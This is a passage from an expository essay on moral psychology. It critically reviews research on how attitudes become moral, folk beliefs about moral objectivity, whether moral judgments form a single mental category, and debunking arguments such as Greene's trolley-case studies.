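| 66 students | Pragmatic | .75 | .70 | 1,438 ms | 1,542 ms |
| 74 students | Pragmatic | .72 | .61 | 1,569 ms | 1,605 ms |
| 71 students | Hedonic | .72 | .56 | 1,733 ms | 1,798 ms |

After rating how morally right or wrong an act was, people were quicker to say whether everyone should do it, and their answers were closer to their own ratings. This was true even for acts they considered morally neutral.

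Van Bavel and colleagues also report that moral ratings were more extreme than pragmatic ones, but the difference is very small. They measured extremity by squaring each rating's distance from the average, which gave 5.85 for moral ratings and 5.59 for pragmatic ones in the first experiment. Taking square roots converts these to 2.42 and 2.36 points on the seven-point scale, a gap of about a twentieth of a point. The largest gap, in the third experiment, was a tenth of a point.

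The wording of the questions could also explain the main result. The pragmatic question was about what would be good "for you", so participants had to shift their attention away from themselves to answer the next question, which was about everybody. In the moral condition, the instructions had already told them to think about what they ought to do, which partly overlaps with the next question. A fairer comparison would have asked whether an act is practical for people in general. The results for pleasure fit this explanation, since pleasure is the more personal of the two nonmoral standards and had the weakest link with what others should do.

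Still, the third experiment shows that a person can judge recycling first as a nuisance and moments later as a duty, and draw different conclusions about other people each time. If Frank thought about the promise to pensioners for a minute, he could probably see the issue as Nina does. The experiment can't explain why Nina thinks of the promise without being asked.

### How attitudes become moral

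Some issues have become moral questions for whole populations. In the mid-twentieth century, Americans mostly treated smoking as a matter of taste, and Paul Rozin has described how many of them came to condemn it. According to a history that Skitka and colleagues cite, the early American laws against abortion owed more to doctors who wanted to keep out midwives and homeopaths than to moral objections.

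To observe the change in individuals, Daniel Wisneski and Skitka showed people pictures and then asked about their moral conviction on abortion. Some saw aborted foetuses, while others saw office furniture, animals being harmed, or disgusting but irrelevant things such as overflowing toilets. For some participants, the pictures went by too fast to recognise. Conviction rose only among people who saw the foetuses for long enough to recognise them. In a second study, the rise was associated with disgust, but not with anger or beliefs about harm.

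In *Attitude moralization*, Skitka, Wisneski and Brandt argue from two experiments and a field study that moralisation is probably neither intuitive nor rooted in perceptions of harm. Pictures that people couldn't consciously see had no effect on moralisation, which is evidence against Haidt's view that moral judgments come from quick, unconscious intuitions. The results on harm are less clear evidence against Gray's dyadic theory. Somebody who already thinks that abortion kills a child can hardly rate it as more harmful after seeing a photograph, but the photograph may still make the harm harder to put out of mind.

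Evidence from the 2012 presidential election is harder for Gray to explain away, because Brandt, Wisneski and Skitka questioned the same people more than once. Voters who felt strongly about a candidate early on later had stronger moral convictions about that candidate, and the reverse was also true. But beliefs about the harm a candidate would do followed conviction and did not precede it. We would expect this order if people condemn first and find the victim afterwards, a possibility that Turiel's reply about the widow in Bhubaneswar left open. The finding may not apply to the widow's case, though, because judging a candidate is very different from judging someone for eating fish, and campaigns supply their supporters with lists of harms.

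Studies of eating meat had different results. Matthew Feinberg and colleagues followed students through a psychology course that emphasised animal welfare, and in two further studies showed people videos about the suffering of farm animals over several sessions. Participants who came to see eating meat as a moral issue had become more disgusted and guilty, but they also recognised more harm and had connected meat with something they already believed, such as that cruelty is wrong. Rozin calls this last step *moral piggybacking*. Some participants moralised meat less after the videos, perhaps because they enjoy eating it and resented the pressure.

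Skitka and her colleagues try to reconcile these findings by distinguishing between recognising a moral issue and feeling more strongly about one. Most Americans already know that abortion is a moral issue for many people, so a shocking picture is enough to strengthen their conviction. But most think of meat as food, so they first have to see that it raises a moral issue, which takes information and some thought. The proposal is sensible, but abortion and meat differ in many other ways, and the studies used different methods. The proposal would gain support if a single brief shock failed to moralise meat for ordinary meat-eaters but succeeded with people who already had doubts about eating it.

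There is less research on how attitudes stop being moral. People with moral convictions seem to resist practical arguments, but moral ones can persuade them. On that evidence, telling Nina how much money the pension cuts would save is unlikely to change her mind, but she might listen to someone who said the present system is unfair to the young.

### Must one of them be mistaken?

If Nina learns that her sister supports the cuts, she may think her sister is mistaken, much as she would if her sister had said that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Or she may think they just feel differently. *Perceived objectivity* is the degree to which a person thinks a claim is true regardless of what anyone believes, so that if two people disagree about it, one of them must be mistaken.

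Seeing a rule as objective is different from seeing it as general. A Brahman would see a rule as objective but not general if he believed that, whatever anybody thinks, widows of his own caste must not eat fish and other widows may. Conversely, a person could judge everybody by a standard that she regards as only her own.

People who hold a position with stronger moral conviction also tend to see it as more objectively true. Morgan and Skitka asked people about issues such as gun control and immigration, and combined the results for 21 issues from three studies. Moral conviction correlated at .50 with how objectively true people thought their position was, and at .44 with how universally they thought it applied. Conviction therefore accounts for about 25% of the variation in perceived objectivity and 19% of the variation in perceived universality, so many people must hold a view as a moral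 conviction without thinking it especially objective.

The best-known work on perceived objectivity is Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley's *The Psychology of Meta-Ethics* (2008). They gave students ethical statements, such as that it is wrong to rob a bank to pay for an expensive holiday, along with statements of fact, convention and taste. Students said whether each was true, false or an opinion. The researchers later told them that someone else had disagreed, and asked whether that person was surely mistaken or whether possibly neither of them was mistaken.

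The students treated the ethical statements as nearly as objective as the facts and much more objective than the conventions and tastes. But while they mostly thought there was a truth about the ethics of robbing banks, they tended to call claims about abortion and assisted death opinions. This is a problem for the view that perceived objectivity distinguishes moral issues from nonmoral ones, because abortion is the issue on which researchers most often find strong moral convictions.

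Goodwin and Darley later found that people see a moral claim as more objective when they think most others agree with it, and that they see claims about wrong acts as more objective than claims about good ones. Matthew Fisher and colleagues reported in 2017 that people who had argued about an issue to win were more likely to say it had an objective answer than people who had argued to learn from each other.

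Theriault, Waytz and colleagues (2017), in *Examining Overlap in Behavioral and Neural Representations of Morals, Facts, and Preferences*, objected that earlier studies had used only a few statements. If most of those statements resemble the one about robbing banks, morality will look objective. They used a larger set, and statistical methods that estimate the results for other statements of the same type. Their participants rated moral claims as more like preferences than like facts.

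In the brain scans, moral claims and preferences also produced similar activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in thinking about other people's minds, while moral claims and facts produced no shared activity. The ratings are better evidence than the scans. The similar activity may occur because moral claims and preferences both make us think about people, which claims about geography seldom do, and we can think about people while believing that some of them are mistaken.

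### The answers on offer

Goodwin and Darley's question about disagreement can also make people look more objectivist than they are. Suppose Nina thinks right and wrong depend on one's culture. If she and her sister belong to the same culture and disagree about whether an act is wrong, she should say that one of them is mistaken, which is what an objectivist would say.

In *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues asked participants about an act that a fellow student and another person had judged in opposite ways. When the other person came from the same culture, participants mostly agreed that at least one of the two had to be wrong. They agreed less when the other person belonged to an isolated tribe with very different values, and less still when he was an alien. The pattern held among students in both the United States and Singapore.

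Thomas Pölzler and Wright therefore offered more choices in *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (2020). Participants could say that moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks, that their truth depends on the individual, that it depends on the culture, or that there is no moral truth. Most denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought the truth depends both on their own beliefs and on those prevalent in their culture.

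Lance Bush and David Moss doubt that answers to any of these questions show what people think about moral truth. In *Misunderstanding Metaethics* (2020), they argue that most participants don't read the questions as philosophers intend them. Someone asked whether two people who disagree about abortion can both be right may say yes because each side has a point, or because the two might have different cases in mind. Someone else may call a claim an "opinion" because nobody can prove it, even though they are sure there is a true answer, as people do when they talk about an unsolved murder.

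Some of the earlier findings fit this objection well. If people take a question about objectivity to be about how sure we can be, they will call a claim objective when nearly everyone agrees with it, and they will distinguish bank robbery from abortion as Goodwin and Darley's students did.

Pölzler and Wright tried to prevent such problems by explaining the options, giving participants practice, and checking whether they had understood. This makes misreading less likely, but people who have never wondered whether moral truth depends on culture can learn the options in a few minutes and choose one, so the researchers may be recording a view that didn't exist before the lesson. Some social psychologists say the same of attitudes in general, but the worry is more serious here because few people have to decide what makes a moral claim true, whereas most have occasion to decide what they think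 of an issue like pensions.

Another reply is that confusion alone should produce messy answers, not regular differences between facts, morals and tastes. This holds if people misread the question at random, but not if most of them misread it in the same way. Misreading is somewhat less of a problem for Morgan and Skitka's result, because the link between conviction and perceived objectivity remained after they controlled for the strength of people's attitudes. If participants had only been reporting how strongly they held their views, the controls should have removed most of that link.

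For *Moral Objectivism in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (2015), James Beebe and colleagues asked people in China, Poland and Ecuador questions like Goodwin and Darley's. The pattern was much the same in all three countries. People were more inclined to regard a moral claim as objective when they felt strongly about it and when they thought others in their society agreed. Either people in very different places have similar ideas about moral truth, or they answer questions about truth by reporting how certain they are.

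## Is there a single moral category in the mind?

A person may insist that an act would be wrong even if everyone permitted it, yet see no harm in it and hesitate to call it immoral. Psychologists have used answers about permission, harm and immorality to identify moral judgments, but these answers often lead to different conclusions. Some of these measures may be poor, or the mind may have no single moral category for them to measure.

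Researchers have defended three views. One is that moral judgments form a single kind with a sharp boundary, as gold does. On this view, some cases are hard to classify only because we don't know enough about them.

A second view is that the category is graded, with typical cases at its centre. *Questioning origins* (Hufendiek, 2025) quotes the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who thinks the boundaries of "moral" are as fuzzy as those of "house" or "vegetable". Churchland describes a spectrum from serious matters, such as enslaving prisoners, to minor ones, such as how to behave at a wedding.

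On the remaining view, "moral" is more like "weed". Gardeners find the word useful and mostly agree that dandelions are weeds, but the only thing that distinguishes weeds from other plants is that gardeners don't want them.

A category can have typical members and still have a sharp boundary. The number 3 may seem a better example of an odd number than 917, but both are equally odd. So finding that killing comes to mind before tax evasion isn't enough to show that the moral category is graded. We would also need to find that people regard some acts as only partly moral matters.

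### Which acts, and which features

In *Representations of moral violations*, Landy (2016) argues that disputes about the moral domain can concern either which acts a person counts as moral violations or which features the person associates with them. Similarly, two people can agree about what poisons are like but disagree about whether the mushrooms in the garden are poisonous.

Landy thinks Turiel's school is roughly right about the features people attribute to moral violations. People see these violations as more wrong than others, as wrong in other cultures too, and as intrinsically harmful. The school's mistake was to think that everyone limits the moral category to justice, rights and welfare. Moral foundations theory describes how people differ in which violations they count as moral, but it covers little about those features.

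If Landy is right, people who say in a questionnaire that they care about loyalty, authority and purity should also think that disloyal, disobedient or impure acts have all the features that Turiel described. Earlier research had found that American conservatives endorse these three foundations more than liberals do, and that people who do well on tests of analytic thinking endorse them less. Landy therefore expected to find both differences in people's judgments of particular acts.

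He tested this in three online studies of 251, 258 and 252 Americans. Participants judged 25 acts, five for each foundation, which earlier participants had rated about equally wrong. In the first study, they rated how wrong each act was and said whether it would be wrong in a country where everyone had agreed it was okay. In the second, they said whether each act was more like assaulting someone without provocation, which always hurts somebody, or like eating with one's hands in a fancy restaurant. The third study included all three judgments, with a new question about whether an act's bad effects were "built in". The table shows how closely the judgments in the third study went with conservatism and with analytic thinking.

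| Trait and judgment | Care | Fairness | Authority | Loyalty | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatism: wrong | −.03 | .03 | .17 | .16 | .30 |
| Conservatism: wrong in the other country | .05 | .14 | .28 | .19 | .32 |
| Conservatism: harm built in | −.04 | −.07 | .11 | .16 | .21 |
| Analytic thinking: wrong | −.07 | −.05 | −.13 | −.21 | −.34 |
| Analytic thinking: wrong in the other country | −.16 | −.22 | −.30 | −.32 | −.38 |
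| Analytic thinking: harm built in | .12 | .03 | −.13 | −.21 | −.24 |

The correlations for authority, loyalty and purity all have the sign that Landy predicted, though most are small. Even the largest correlation with conservatism, .32, accounts for only about 10% of the variation. Conservatives judged unkind acts much as liberals did, so they were not just reacting more negatively to everything. Another 250 participants rated how "grossed out" they felt by the impure acts, and these ratings correlated less with politics (.12) than the moral judgments did (.24 on average).

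The results for analytic thinking are harder to interpret. Analytic thinkers were also less likely to say that unkind and unfair acts would be wrong in the other country, although they thought these acts were about as wrong at home as other participants did. They may just be better at imagining a society with other customs, as Royzman and colleagues had suggested.

A more serious gap is that Landy never asked participants which of the 25 acts they considered moral violations. He inferred it from their politics and their way of thinking. A direct test would have each person classify the acts, then check whether the ones they call moral have the features. It is also unclear how reliably the features occur together. In the third study, ratings of built-in harm correlated at only .32 with ratings of wrongness and .36 with judgments about the other country. These low correlations are less of a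 problem for a graded category than for a sharply defined one whose features always occur together, and Landy requires only that moral violations *tend* to have the features.

His averages also differ from what Turiel's school would expect. In the first study, participants said that about half of the acts would still be wrong in the other country, and this hardly varied between foundations: 2.34 out of five for care, 2.47 for fairness, 2.56 for authority, 2.34 for loyalty and 2.32 for purity. The acts were considered about equally wrong, so this supports the suspicion that people generalise a rule partly because they think breaking it is serious, whatever the rule is about.

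### Five kinds of norm

Someone who queues only because everybody else does would stop if the others stopped. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls a norm *social* if people follow it only on condition that others follow it and expect them to. In her theory, people follow a moral norm whatever others do or expect, so the two kinds of norm exclude each other. The distinction, on this account, is closely related to *internalisation*, the process by which a norm becomes part of how people see themselves, so that they comply without outside pressure.

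Deutchman and Yang (2026), in *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization*, tested whether the divide is this sharp. Their study was preregistered, meaning that they published their plans before collecting the data. They randomly assigned each of 535 Americans to one of five types of norm: conventional, fairness, harm, generosity or purity. Each participant judged eight acts of that type, four that people should do and four that they should avoid, on 100-point sliders.

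Deutchman and Yang used three indicators of internalisation. They asked whether participants would do the act because they wanted to or because others expected it (intrinsic motivation), how important it was to do or avoid it, and whether they would be more likely to do it if others were watching or doing the same (sensitivity to reputation). They predicted that harm norms would be the most internalised and conventional norms the least. The table shows by how many points harm norms differed from each of the other types. Positive numbers are differences in the predicted direction, and "none" means no reliable difference.

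| Indicator | Conventional | Fairness | Generosity | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of doing required acts | none | none | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Importance of avoiding forbidden acts | 10.8 | 5.5 | 10.6 | none |
| Intrinsic motivation, required acts | 9.5 | 18.0 | none | none |
| Intrinsic motivation, forbidden acts | none | none | none | −13.6 |
| Less sensitivity to reputation, required acts | 9.8 | 6.2 | none | 8.7 |
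| Less sensitivity to reputation, forbidden acts | none | none | none | none |

Deutchman and Yang conclude that people generally internalise harm norms the most and conventional norms the least, but that the difference is one of degree, not of kind. However, only ten of the 24 comparisons in the table came out as predicted. Participants also thought it more important to follow conventions than to do what generosity or purity requires, by 9 and 12 points.

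The reputation results are the least secure. Deutchman and Yang had planned to combine four questions, two of them reverse-scored, into one scale, but the answers were so inconsistent that the scale's reliability was negative. They departed from the preregistered plan by dropping the two reverse-scored questions, and they say that no strong conclusions can be drawn from the measure. They also analysed required and forbidden acts separately, instead of together as planned, after finding that the patterns differed.

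The questions about motivation have a different problem. For required acts, one question contrasts acting because "you actually want to" with acting because you are supposed to. A woman who would love to keep a whole inheritance but gives her brother half because she thinks it is right might choose "supposed to", and so appear not to have internalised the norm. This may be why fairness scored lowest for motivation, below even the conventions, although participants considered acting fairly very important. Deutchman and Yang suggest instead that fairness is closer to a social norm than to a moral one. Wanting to do a forbidden act is hardly evidence of having internalised the rule against it, so the −13.6 for purity may mean only that people find impure acts more tempting than harmful ones.

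Perceived harm seems to explain some of the differences. In exploratory analyses, it accounted for part of the gap in motivation between harm norms and conventions, and for all of the difference in internalisation between social and moral norms. Deutchman and Yang take this as support for Gray's dyadic theory. But participants rated harm and motivation in the same session, so the analyses can't show that seeing harm leads people to internalise a norm.

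The study leaves open whether the moral category is graded. The averages for the five types of norm are close together and sometimes overlap, but this could happen even if every participant drew a sharp line, provided they drew it in different places, as the Hindu participants may have done. Each participant also judged only one type of norm. Someone who sees only conventions may use the whole slider to rank them, but would put them all near the bottom if the list also included assault. A study in which everyone judged all five types would better test whether there is a gap in the middle of the scale.

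### What an act reveals about a person

If moral violations form one kind, we might expect people to draw similar conclusions from all of them. *Separate and unequal* (Adams, Ybarra and Schwabe, 2026) tested this with 14 one-sentence descriptions, such as "Dave failed to help a member of his family". The descriptions covered one good act and one bad act for each of seven domains: family, reciprocity, bravery, hierarchy, equality, property and sharing with one's community. American participants rated how principled, ethical and morally upstanding each man was.

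In all three studies (of 60, 104 and 142 people), ratings of the good man and the bad man differed most for equality and property. Participants were also more likely to attribute these acts to character than to circumstances. In the second study, such acts most affected whether participants would, for instance, tell the man a secret or share a car with him. In the third, some participants had to remember an eight-digit number while judging, but this didn't change the pattern.

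The wording may explain much of the result for equality. Theo "showed equal kindness and compassion to all others", while Mark "helped a member of his family". We would learn more about Theo than about Mark even if we gave equality and family the same moral weight. Adams and colleagues checked that differences in how positive or negative the acts seemed could not account for the pattern, but each domain had only one pair of sentences, so it is hard to separate the effect of the domain from the effect of the wording.

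Even if the differences are real, morality could still be a single category, since members of one category can differ in many ways. The study included no breaches of convention, so it couldn't test whether violations of equality and of family duty resemble each other more than either resembles bad table manners.

### Is morality like memory?

Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley (2014), in *Are moral judgments unified?*, argue that moral judgments have nothing important in common. Researchers often study a few examples and then draw conclusions about moral judgment in general, which they argue is reasonable only if moral judgments share a feature that other judgments lack. They consider six candidates: what the judgments are about, how it feels to make them, what force they have, what form they take, what function they serve, and which brain mechanisms produce them. They conclude that none of the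 six unites moral judgments.

It is hard to find a feature that all moral judgments share and no other judgments have. If we define moral judgments as judgments about harm, we leave out condemnations of harmless acts. A broader definition, which covers whatever matters to a community, would include judgments about dress codes. We could instead define moral judgments by their function of helping people cooperate, but the rule about which side of the road to drive on also serves that function.

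Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), in *Is moral phenomenology unified?*, argues that moral experience has no single distinctive feeling. Some philosophers say that we experience a moral obligation as a felt demand, based on a sense of what is fitting. He replies that such descriptions either fail to cover all moral obligations or also cover nonmoral ones. For example, a guest who arrives without a present may feel such a demand very strongly, even though bringing one is a matter of etiquette.

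In a chapter excerpted in Ethical Psychology (2017), he also compares morality to memory. Remembering a fact and remembering how to ride a bicycle are so different that neuroscientists could not find a neural basis for memory as such. They made progress once they stopped looking for one and studied each kind separately. He thinks moral psychology would benefit from doing the same.

Deutchman and Yang cite research in which people considered intentions when judging harm but not when judging impurity. A theory of moral judgment based only on experiments about harm would therefore overstate the role of intentions.

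But vegetables would fail the demand for a feature that all members share and nothing else has, and people still learn and use that category. The argument therefore counts much more against a single kind with a sharp boundary than against a graded category. Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley can answer that a graded category doesn't help researchers generalise, because what is true of carrots may not be true of tomatoes. That seems right, so researchers could state which violations they studied and make no claims about others, without having to settle whether morality is one category.

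### What brain scans can show

One of the six candidates is a shared brain mechanism, which researchers have looked for by scanning people while they judge several kinds of violations. In *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology* (Hopp and colleagues, 2023), 64 participants rated short descriptions of acts that violated either a moral foundation or only a social norm. One of the social norm violations was eating cereal with water instead of milk, according to PsyPost's *New neuroscience research provides fascinating insights into the mystery of moral cognition* (2023).

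Hopp and colleagues first used the scans to compare the average activity in each brain region. Moral violations produced more activity than breaches of social norms in areas that people use for *theory of mind*, which is working out what others think and intend. The researchers then looked at the detailed pattern of activity across the cortex. Each foundation had its own pattern, which a computer program could use to identify the foundation a participant was judging.

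Hopp did the research as a doctoral student at UC Santa Barbara. According to the university, he thinks the findings show that the view of morality as one thing may be compatible with the view of it as several.

The activity that moral judgments share may also occur in other kinds of thinking. People also use theory of mind to follow a novel or guess what a colleague wants. A description of cruelty may prompt readers to think more about the minds of the people involved than a description of watery cereal does. That alone could produce the difference, even if people had no category of moral violations. Watery cereal is also so trivial that many readers may not think anyone did wrong. To isolate what is moral about a judgment, researchers would need to compare moral violations with breaches of convention that people condemn as strongly and that involve other people just as much.

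White, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Neural correlates of conventional and harm/welfare-based moral decision-making*, used comparisons closer to Turiel's. They scanned 23 people who rated the wrongness of harmful acts, breaches of convention and neutral events. The transgressions produced more activity than the neutral events in parts of the frontal cortex and the anterior insula, regions that other researchers had linked to decision-making. These regions, too, have many uses outside morality.

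Differences between patterns are no easier to interpret. A program might learn to distinguish stories about theft from stories about incest because they bring different scenes and emotions to mind. It might distinguish stories about cats from stories about dogs for the same reason, though both are about pets. So separate patterns don't show that people lack a single moral category. A more informative study would train the program to tell moral violations from equally serious breaches of convention using only harm and fairness, then test it on purity and loyalty. If it succeeded, judgments of moral violations would have something in common that judgments of conventional ones lack.

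Chen et al. (2025) found a similar mixture of overlap and difference in a less artificial task, in which people watched a full-length film in the scanner without being asked to judge anything. Brain activity differed markedly between four dimensions, which they call virtue, vice, hierarchy and rebellion, but some activity was shared, particularly in the temporoparietal junction and the inferior parietal lobe. Since the dimensions include virtue, the shared activity can't be specific to violations. But the film had no equivalent of a conventional violation, such as Turiel's example of wearing pyjamas to school, so the study can't show whether the shared activity is specific to morality.

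Hopp, Youk and colleagues looked for a neural pattern that predicts how wrong people judge an act to be (*A sensitive and specific neural signature robustly predicts graded computations of moral wrongness*). Finding one would not show that the moral category itself is graded, because a small lie may be only slightly wrong and still be entirely a moral matter.

### Did people invent the distinction?

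In "Morality: A Historical Invention", a chapter of the *Atlas of Moral Psychology*, Machery argues that the distinction between moral and nonmoral norms is a product of history. On this view, people everywhere have norms, but only some societies have come to treat some of them as distinctly moral, and children in those societies learn the distinction from others.

Stich reaches a similar conclusion by elimination. He thinks neither philosophers' intuitions nor Turiel's features have picked out a special subset of moral judgments. He infers that there is probably no such subset, and so no faculty for making moral judgments that could have evolved.

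The weakest step in the argument is the inference that because one cluster of features fails, no cluster exists. Stich grants that a better cluster may exist, though he knows of no plausible candidate. His claim that Turiel's cluster "shatters" in the seven societies he studied with Fessler is also too strong, since people there still condemned the acts in nearly every case.

Preschool children in several countries already treat hitting differently from breaches of a dress code. This is the hardest observation to reconcile with Machery's view that the moral category is an invention. He can accept it, though, because a child who thinks that permission can't excuse hitting has singled out certain harms but has not yet grouped them with cheating, ingratitude and betrayal. Societies may have invented that wider category even if evolution prepared children to treat unprovoked violence as special.

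An invention can also have a sharp boundary. People invented chess, and there is seldom any doubt about whether a move is legal. A secular American could have a clear and stable category of moral norms that guides what she condemns, while someone raised elsewhere has none. So Machery's claim doesn't directly compete with the other two views. They concern how the category is structured in the minds of people who have it, while his claim is about where it came from and whether everyone has it.

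In *The Domain of Morality*, Reichlin (2024) defends the older idea that morality is a unified domain. He defines it by a set of features that he argues establish a "rather sharp distinction" between moral and conventional rules. He answers three objections from the empirical literature: that moral judgment depends on sentiments, that people condemn harmless acts, and that they don't always treat moral rules as universal and independent of authority.

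Someone can keep the definition despite all three by saying that a sentiment may prompt a judgment without being part of what makes it moral, that a person who condemns a harmless act has misapplied the concept or sees a harm others miss, and that a person who excuses whipping in the past is making an exception that needs a moral reason. These replies are consistent, but they allow that people may not follow the definition. They show that we could draw a sharp line, and perhaps that we have good reasons to, but we still need studies like Landy's to find out whether people's minds already contain that line.

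Hufendiek doubts that anyone can draw the line between moral and nonmoral norms without taking sides on ethical questions. She compares "morality" with "wellbeing". A researcher who asks whether commuting harms wellbeing has to decide whether wellbeing is happiness, satisfaction with life or flourishing, and that decision involves a value judgment even if it is made only for convenience. Similarly, those who trace the origin of morality to caring for others and those who trace it to treating partners as equals may agree about what happened in prehistory but disagree about what matters most in morality.

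*Moral Content is Varied, And Premature Definitions Should Not Constrain It*, a reply by Giner-Sorolla, Myers and Rottman to the psychologist Audun Dahl, likewise warns against settling on a definition too soon. Researchers can follow this advice for many purposes. Landy, for example, needed no ethical theory to investigate the factual question of whether Americans who condemn disloyalty think it would be wrong in every country. Hufendiek's point applies if someone then concludes that these Americans treat disloyalty as a moral matter, because that conclusion depends on whether holding in every country is what makes a judgment moral.

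## Can facts about people's values show what ought to be valued?

Suppose researchers settled every dispute about the widow in Bhubaneswar. They find that nearly everyone there thinks she must not eat fish, would think so whatever the elders said, and calls it a moral matter. We could still ask whether she does anything wrong. Someone who thinks the findings answer this might argue as follows:

1. Most people judge that X is wrong.
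2. Therefore, X is wrong.

Someone might argue that an act is wrong because most people judge it wrong. The premise is about what people think, and the conclusion is about what they ought to do. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality move from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be without giving a reason for the step. This argument needs another premise, something like "whatever most people judge wrong is wrong".

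No survey could support that premise, since a survey only records more judgments. The premise is also hard to believe. Most people in Bhubaneswar condemn the widow's meal and most people in Hyde Park don't, so if both majorities were right, the meal would be both wrong and not wrong. A relativist can avoid the contradiction by saying that the meal is wrong in Bhubaneswar but not in Hyde Park. But this implies that anyone who opposed slavery in a society that mostly accepted it was mistaken, and would remain so until most people there agreed with them.

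Perhaps majority opinion doesn't make anything wrong but is evidence of what is wrong. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that majorities can be very reliable. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if each has a 40% chance, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. So we would need to know whether people tend to be right about the question, and we can't learn that by counting their answers. The calculation also requires independent judgments, and people who learned their norms from the same neighbours don't judge independently.

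Turiel classified a judgment as moral by how a person holds it, so this classification doesn't show that the judgment is correct. For example, a segregationist who says that black and white children must not share a school, in any country and whatever the law allows, gives all the answers that Turiel called moral.

### Values in the definition of "moral"

Hufendiek holds that even the line between moral and nonmoral norms depends on ethical assumptions. To support this, she uses the philosopher Anna Alexandrova's idea of a *mixed claim*, an empirical hypothesis in which defining at least one variable presupposes a value judgment, such as a moral or political one.

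Hufendiek finds such claims throughout research on the evolution of morality. Michael Tomasello, for example, writes that the "ultimate source" of our sense of "ought" is a kind of cooperation in which partners see each other as equally deserving. Evidence could support or undermine the claim that early humans came to see their partners this way. Hufendiek thinks the further claim that this step made them moral reflects a commitment to equality.

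Philip Kitcher's theory shows how a mixed claim can lead to a circular argument. Kitcher traces ethics to discussions around the campfire, in which early humans agreed on rules to remedy failures of altruism. As Hufendiek reads him, he counts a later change as progress if it remedies such failures, because that was the original function of ethics. But he calls those discussions the beginning of ethics partly because he already thinks ethics is for fixing failures of altruism among equals. His history therefore can't independently support his standard of progress.

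Her argument relies on there being no agreed criterion yet, and she allows that future research might discover a category that doesn't depend on our values. For now, psychologists can distinguish several categories, but their findings alone can't show which one should be called "moral". Even if they could, the segregationist's judgment might belong to that category.

### Judgments with suspicious causes

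The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* says that nobody proposes to infer morality directly from survey results. Philosophers who use such results usually add a moral or philosophical premise openly. One argument of this kind is the *debunking argument*, which tries to undermine trust in a judgment by showing what caused it.

In the best-known example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen. Most people think it is acceptable to divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one man, but unacceptable to push a large stranger off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley. Diverting the trolley fits *consequentialist* theories, which hold that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Refusing to push the stranger fits *deontological* theories, which hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best outcome.

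The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged such cases. He concluded that emotional reactions drive deontological judgments, whereas more deliberate reasoning drives consequentialist ones. In his chapter *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, he argued that we should therefore trust the deontological judgments less. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, sets out what he considers the best version of the argument, roughly as follows:

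1. The emotional processes behind deontological judgments respond to whether a harm is "personal", as pushing someone is.
2. Whether a harm is personal is morally irrelevant.
3. So deontological judgments respond to something morally irrelevant.
4. So deontological judgments, unlike consequentialist ones, carry no real weight.

Premise 1 is empirical and premise 2 is a moral claim. Berker objects that the argument doesn't need the brain scans, because it is just as plausible without the word "emotional". It depends on which features of a case people respond to and whether those features matter morally, and brain scans can't show whether they matter. He also doubts that "personal" is the right description of what people respond to. Frances Kamm imagined five people on a giant revolving tray, whom you can save only by pushing the tray so that it hits and kills a bystander. She thinks this is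 permissible, although the harm is up close.

In *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, a reply he marked as work in progress, Greene (2010) agrees that science alone can't yield a moral conclusion, but argues that it can help support one when combined with a moral premise. For example, if research shows that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions in capital cases, that finding and the premise that race ought to make no difference together imply that some of those decisions are unfair.

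For the trolley cases, Greene relies on an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2009. In it, separate groups judged different ways of making the stranger fall.

| How the stranger falls | Said it was acceptable |
|---|---|
| Pushed by hand | 31% |
| Pushed with a pole | 33% |
| Dropped through a trapdoor by a switch beside him | 59% |
| Dropped through a trapdoor by a switch elsewhere | 63% |

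Touching the stranger and distance made almost no difference, but approval nearly doubled when the killer used a switch instead of muscular force. Nobody could have worked this out without experiments, so Greene is right that they can contribute something important to such arguments. Berker is right about the brain scans, and Greene more or less concedes this, since he says his moral argument could do without them.

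The step to the final conclusion is the weakest. If muscular force is morally irrelevant, people should give the same verdict on pushing the stranger and on dropping him through a trapdoor, but the experiment doesn't show whether they should accept both or condemn both. Greene also reports that people's judgments depend partly on whether a death is a means of saving the others or a side effect, a distinction many philosophers consider morally relevant.

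Berker adds that a deontologist could make a parallel complaint against consequentialist judgments, for instance that they ignore the separateness of persons. Greene answers that consequentialists judge these cases only by the number of deaths, so muscular force doesn't influence them. On this account, they aren't responding to an irrelevant factor, but they are disregarding everything except the number of deaths, which is what the deontologist objects to.

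In 2014 Greene also argued that automatic reactions are reliable only where evolution, culture or personal experience has shaped them by trial and error, so we should rely more on conscious reasoning when a moral problem is unfamiliar. Dale (2020) criticises this notion of unfamiliarity in *Neurons and normativity*. Sackris and Dale argue that even if our moral judgments come from two such systems, one automatic and one conscious, we have no clear grounds for preferring either. Conscious reasoning also needs a starting assumption. Someone who counts lives must already think that each life counts equally, because counting doesn't establish that.

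### Does the cause of a judgment matter at all?

Greene also applies this kind of argument to incest, which many participants in earlier studies condemned even when they saw no victim. He suggests that our aversion evolved because the children of close relatives are more likely to have genetic diseases. Suppose a half-brother and half-sister meet as adults, fall in love and choose to be sterilised. Greene asks why our repulsion should carry any moral weight if disease is not a concern in their case.

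Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, replies that the evolutionary story makes no difference to whether we should condemn all incest. If we can find a good reason to condemn it, the origin of our aversion doesn't make that reason worse. If we can't, we should probably stop condemning it, wherever the aversion came from. At most, the story might prompt us to ask whether we have a good reason.

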